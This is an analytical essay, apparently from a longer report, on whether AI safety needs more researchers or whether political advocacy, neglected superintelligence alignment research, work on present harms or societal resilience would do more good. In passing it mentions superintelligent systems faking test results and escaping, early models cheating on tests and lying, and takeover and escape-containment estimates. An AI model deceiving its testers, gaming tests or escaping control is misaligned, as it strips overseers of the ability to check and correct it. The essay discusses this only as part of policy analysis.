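Each version of the calculation ranks a different topic as most under-served, but the results don't all deserve the same attention. Whether the psychologists' work belongs under Companions is a factual question that someone could settle in a week by reading their papers. The panels disagree partly about values, which reading can't settle. The shortage of people working on groups of agents appears with either panel's weights, whether or not the psychologists are counted. It would disappear only if groups of agents deserved less than a fifteenth of Monitoring's weight.

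The foundation still has to find out why only three people work on groups of agents, so it calls eight researchers who monitor single agents. Two had never thought of studying groups, and six say that an experiment with hundreds of agents costs more than their annual computing budget. None has tried and failed. The foundation therefore pays for a shared system on which several teams can run large experiments, and offers the three existing researchers money to hire. It also calls the people who study Companions, and most of them say that companies won't release conversation logs. The foundation hires nobody in that area for now and spends a small amount on collecting chats from volunteers.

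## Arguments that more safety research is not the main need

In the example above, the foundation hired nobody to study companion chatbots because researchers in that field lacked data that only companies could release. Some people think AI safety as a whole is in a similar position, and that something else would now do more good than extra researchers. They disagree about what, mainly because they have different views on how hard alignment is, how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and whether anyone will act on what researchers find.

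### Political will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues for advocacy in a 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He runs CeSIA, a think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

Segerie's main evidence is that companies and governments don't use the safeguards they already have. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied its rivals' best practices would have scored 59%. Governments still don't require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended it for years. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, but that companies have the time and willingness to adopt far fewer than he once expected.

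Segerie blames low awareness among the people who make and enforce policy. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums don't know that serious people are worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed very advanced AI or losing control of it, but he counts only about three who push for safety even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

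Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter thought this was misleading, had Claude check every submission, and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but said that only about nine submissions discussed extinction or a comparable disaster.

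Unused safeguards don't prove that advocacy is worth more than research. That depends on how good the safeguards are:

risk removed = share of the risk that known safeguards could remove × how widely people use them

If known safeguards could remove 60% of the risk, but people use them only 20% as widely as they should, the safeguards remove 12% of the risk. Raising their use to 30% would remove another six percentage points, while improving the methods from 60% to 70% would remove only two more. But if known safeguards could remove only 10% of the risk, the same increase in use would remove one more point, while improving the methods from 10% to 20% would remove two. So if both improvements cost the same, advocacy for wider use reduces risk more than research does when good methods go unused, but less when the methods are poor.

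Segerie's case is strongest for current and near-future systems. He grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, and one commenter recalled that Shlegeris's list was for AI of roughly human ability. Segerie's best answer is that we would find out whether the safeguards are enough by using them. Incident reports and outside tests produce evidence that companies have little reason to volunteer.

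Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He first put the risk at about 45% if the world keeps trying as little as it does now, and about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has since raised the 7% to about 19%, so the agreement would cut the risk by 58% rather than 84%. That is still a large reduction, but part of it comes from safety research that the agreement would give people time to do and apply, so the agreement would reduce risk less if researchers had nothing to do with the extra time.

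Advocates also need research to make their case. Segerie uses one paper on misbehaviour by AI agents in most of his presentations to policymakers, and he says research is how the field finds risks nobody has thought of.

Segerie cites a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of CAIP, a Washington policy group, that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would prefer one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. But these researchers study policy, so someone could agree that think tanks should write fewer papers and meet more politicians, and still want more technical alignment research.

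Persuasion is also slow. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. This may be feasible because his target audience is small. If 1,000 people each needed ten meetings, and each advocate could hold 200 meetings a year, 50 advocates could finish the campaign in a year.

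Even if advocates persuade people, those people may not act. One campaigner from ControlAI helped bring about parliamentary hearings on superintelligence in Canada, which is impressive for one person, but a hearing doesn't make any company use a safeguard. Advocacy can also backfire by making safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed, although both could get worse.

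One commenter doubted that current best practices are sufficient but still thought that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move towards advocacy if they would be reasonably good at it. That seems right for some of the thousands of people fellowships turn away, since the field would lose little research if they did something else.

### Research that misses the core problem

Other critics want more research of a kind that few people do. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks they choose problems they can solve over the ones most likely to determine whether humanity survives.

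*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 post, explains why this might happen. AI companies already employ people who know how to improve the behaviour of current models, and experiments on those models give quick results. Better-behaved models also earn money, and funders can tell whether a project succeeded. Work on superintelligence has none of these advantages. A superintelligent system might detect that it is being tested and fake the results, and if it were capable enough to escape, nobody could repeat the test.

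Estimates of how many people work on this problem differ widely. The post gives a guess of "mid tens of people" worldwide working on its most important questions. In *PSA*, from June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett could name only the Alignment Research Center, probably a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. The most detailed reply gave a figure of "a few hundred" for direct alignment work, because its author included people who study how to supervise current models, how those models work internally and how their training generalises.

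Fifty people would be 8% of McAleese's 600 technical researchers, and 300 would be half. The two sides mostly agree about what these researchers do each day but disagree about whether it will help with superintelligence.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also made this complaint in 2023, before most of the field's growth, when OpenAI had about seven people on its scalable alignment team. If the critics are right, hiring hundreds more people has barely reduced the shortage that matters most to them. A commenter on Finke's count of company publications went further, claiming that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams, because it would be easier to get the companies shut down.

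That conclusion holds only if applied work is almost useless for more advanced systems, and the evidence so far is more encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that researchers didn't know whether models would stay aligned after a large increase in reinforcement learning, which might have taught them to deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. Some early models trained this way did cheat on tests and lie, but Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

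Applied methods have kept working, more or less, through several generations of models, but none of those models was a superintelligence, so this can't settle the dispute. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned", yet he called his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike also works at Anthropic, and people inside AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't but also have incentives to believe their work will succeed.

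A commenter on *PSA* pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" can mean either finding methods that work for systems of any ability or aligning the first superintelligent systems well enough that they can help align their successors. Improvements to current methods are much more likely to be enough for the second goal, provided the first systems have time to do that alignment work before someone builds stronger ones.

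Commenters also argued about whether theory or experiment usually comes first in science, and the early history of nuclear reactors supports both sides. Before anyone had built a self-sustaining reactor, physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow if each generation of neutrons was larger than the last, and they had already invented control rods to stop it. But they couldn't calculate some of the quantities they needed, so they took measurements on smaller piles of uranium, which were safe to study and from which they learned a lot about larger ones. Applied alignment research is a good bet if today's models are also safe to study and informative about more powerful ones, but not if superintelligent systems behave in ways that weaker models never do.

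Suppose the core problem deserves as much effort as all other technical safety research combined, but has 50 researchers while the rest has 550. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher would do 11 times as much good on the core problem as elsewhere in the field. But people disagree about how much effort it deserves, and a newcomer would find few mentors and no reliable way to tell whether their work was making progress. A funder who takes the problem seriously might achieve more by funding a small group around someone with a good record than by funding 50 isolated newcomers.

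### Present harms

People who work on the harms of existing AI systems complain instead that talk of powerful future AI distracts from those harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As *Future Shock* recounts, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within two days. They supported several of the letter's recommendations, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from real harms such as exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

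*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that a focus on unlikely disasters takes limited talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. According to this argument, those people have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with risks that may never materialise.

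In Silva's data, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, though the number of safety papers grew much faster. *Mind the Gap!* counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics over the whole period. But ethics research might have grown more without the interest in catastrophic risk.

AI safety and AI ethics seem to compete little for philanthropic money. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it would probably spend most of the money on its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, and little on AI ethics. The two fields are more likely to compete where one budget covers both, as in a company's safety department or a government research programme. A better test would be to check whether funders who supported AI ethics before 2023 cut those grants as they spent more on catastrophic risk.

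Competition for attention is easier to imagine, because news programmes and summits have limited time. *AI Risks* (2023) describes rival camps that each present their own view as the only enlightened one, and warns that lawmakers may miss what is behind the arguments. But extreme risks aren't dominating official discussions now. According to Segerie, the most recent G7 meeting put child safety first among AI risks, and its ministers' declaration didn't mention loss of control. In the UN submissions, "cyber" appeared about 35 times as often as "superintelligence".

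Concern about one harm can also increase concern about another. In a comment on Segerie's post, a professional policy advocate described an experiment by the research group Social Change Lab, which tested messages about 11 harms on about 3,500 people. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. This suggests that the two camps could often help each other, though the commenter didn't say whether reading about extinction changed how much people cared about present harms.

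Competition for researchers may be the most serious of the three. *Mind the Gap!* found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record of safety and ethics work. This classification is loose, since one keyword from the other field makes a record mixed, but it suggests that many researchers could work on either. A fellowship that pays only for research on catastrophic risk could therefore draw some of them away from work on present harms.

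How much this matters depends largely on how soon powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years may accept slower progress on biased hiring software, but they would have little reason to if they expected it in 50 years. Values matter too, since some people think those already being hurt should come first whatever the forecast.

### Societal resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want society to get better at absorbing AI's effects. They regard alignment as one of many defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, one company's well-aligned model gives limited protection, because an attacker can use a different one. Like Segerie, they are recommending their own line of work, since the essay announces a new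 non-profit, STABL, to study resilience.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about a research paper, gives examples of resilience. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them, and remedying the damage. If an attacker uses AI to shut down a power grid, the operator needs to be able to restart it from a complete shutdown, and a country may have to rerun an election if a fake video misleads enough voters. Both remedies work no matter which company made the model or whether anyone aligned it.

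Kapoor and colleagues don't measure how neglected resilience is, which would be hard to do. An engineer who prepares a power grid for storms also prepares it for cyberattacks, but counts of AI safety staff don't include her. Resilience to AI could therefore look tiny in a list of AI grants while governments and utilities spend billions on closely related work. Funders have also started to notice resilience; the OpenAI Foundation, for example, plans to make grants for it. Much of the need is for spare equipment, trained staff and emergency plans, so extra research would help mainly where nobody knows which defence works.

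Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous AI system escapes, and society could contain 90% of such systems. The chance of disaster is then 2%. Alignment research that halved the chance of escape would lower the chance of disaster to 1%, and so would better defences that contained 95% of the systems. The main objection to relying on resilience is that it may fail against the most dangerous systems.

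If the systems were instead so capable that society could contain only one escape in ten, the chance of disaster would be 18%. Halving the chance of escape would lower it by nine percentage points, while doubling society's success rate, from 10% to 20%, would lower it by only two. So resilience is a good alternative to alignment only when society can usually contain the systems that escape.

The pace of AI progress affects which kind of system to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would transform society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, which would leave time to strengthen institutions. According to an essay OpenAI published in 2026, progress could continue at its recent speed until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of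 slow change and argues that progress on alignment is urgent.

One useful test is whether AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat an experiment in which agents wrote two papers and reviewers rejected both. If newer agents pass, the case for relying on slow institutional change gets weaker. But resilience takes years to build, so a short timeline is also a reason to start now on the measures that can be ready soonest.

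### The view that the field is already too large

Some critics think there is too much AI safety work because the danger it addresses is exaggerated. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't describe a coherent set of existing or near-future technologies, and that the idea shapes how people allocate resources. If she is right, a budget for "AI safety" covers things that have little in common, and funders would do more good by directing the money at the harms of particular products.

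Narayanan and Kapoor are less dismissive, since they expect AI to become much more advanced. But they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they think controlling AI doesn't require technical breakthroughs. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms included inequality. This is mainly an argument against drastic policies. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major goal, which takes research.

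The field may not be too large even if the danger is remote. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people, or 800,000 expected deaths. If the $1.85 billion that thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 lowered that chance by 1% of its value, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths at about $230,000 each. American road-safety regulators accept much higher costs to prevent a death, but the best global health charities can do it for far less. If the chance of extinction were one in 100, the same 1% reduction would cost about $2,300 per expected death prevented, which compares well with those charities.

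The 1% reduction is an invented number, and it affects the cost per prevented death as much as the size of the danger does. If the spending lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01% of its value instead of 1%, each prevented death would cost 100 times as much. So someone could take the danger seriously and still agree with the sceptics that the current budget is too large, because they think that companies will ignore the findings or that most researchers study the wrong problem.
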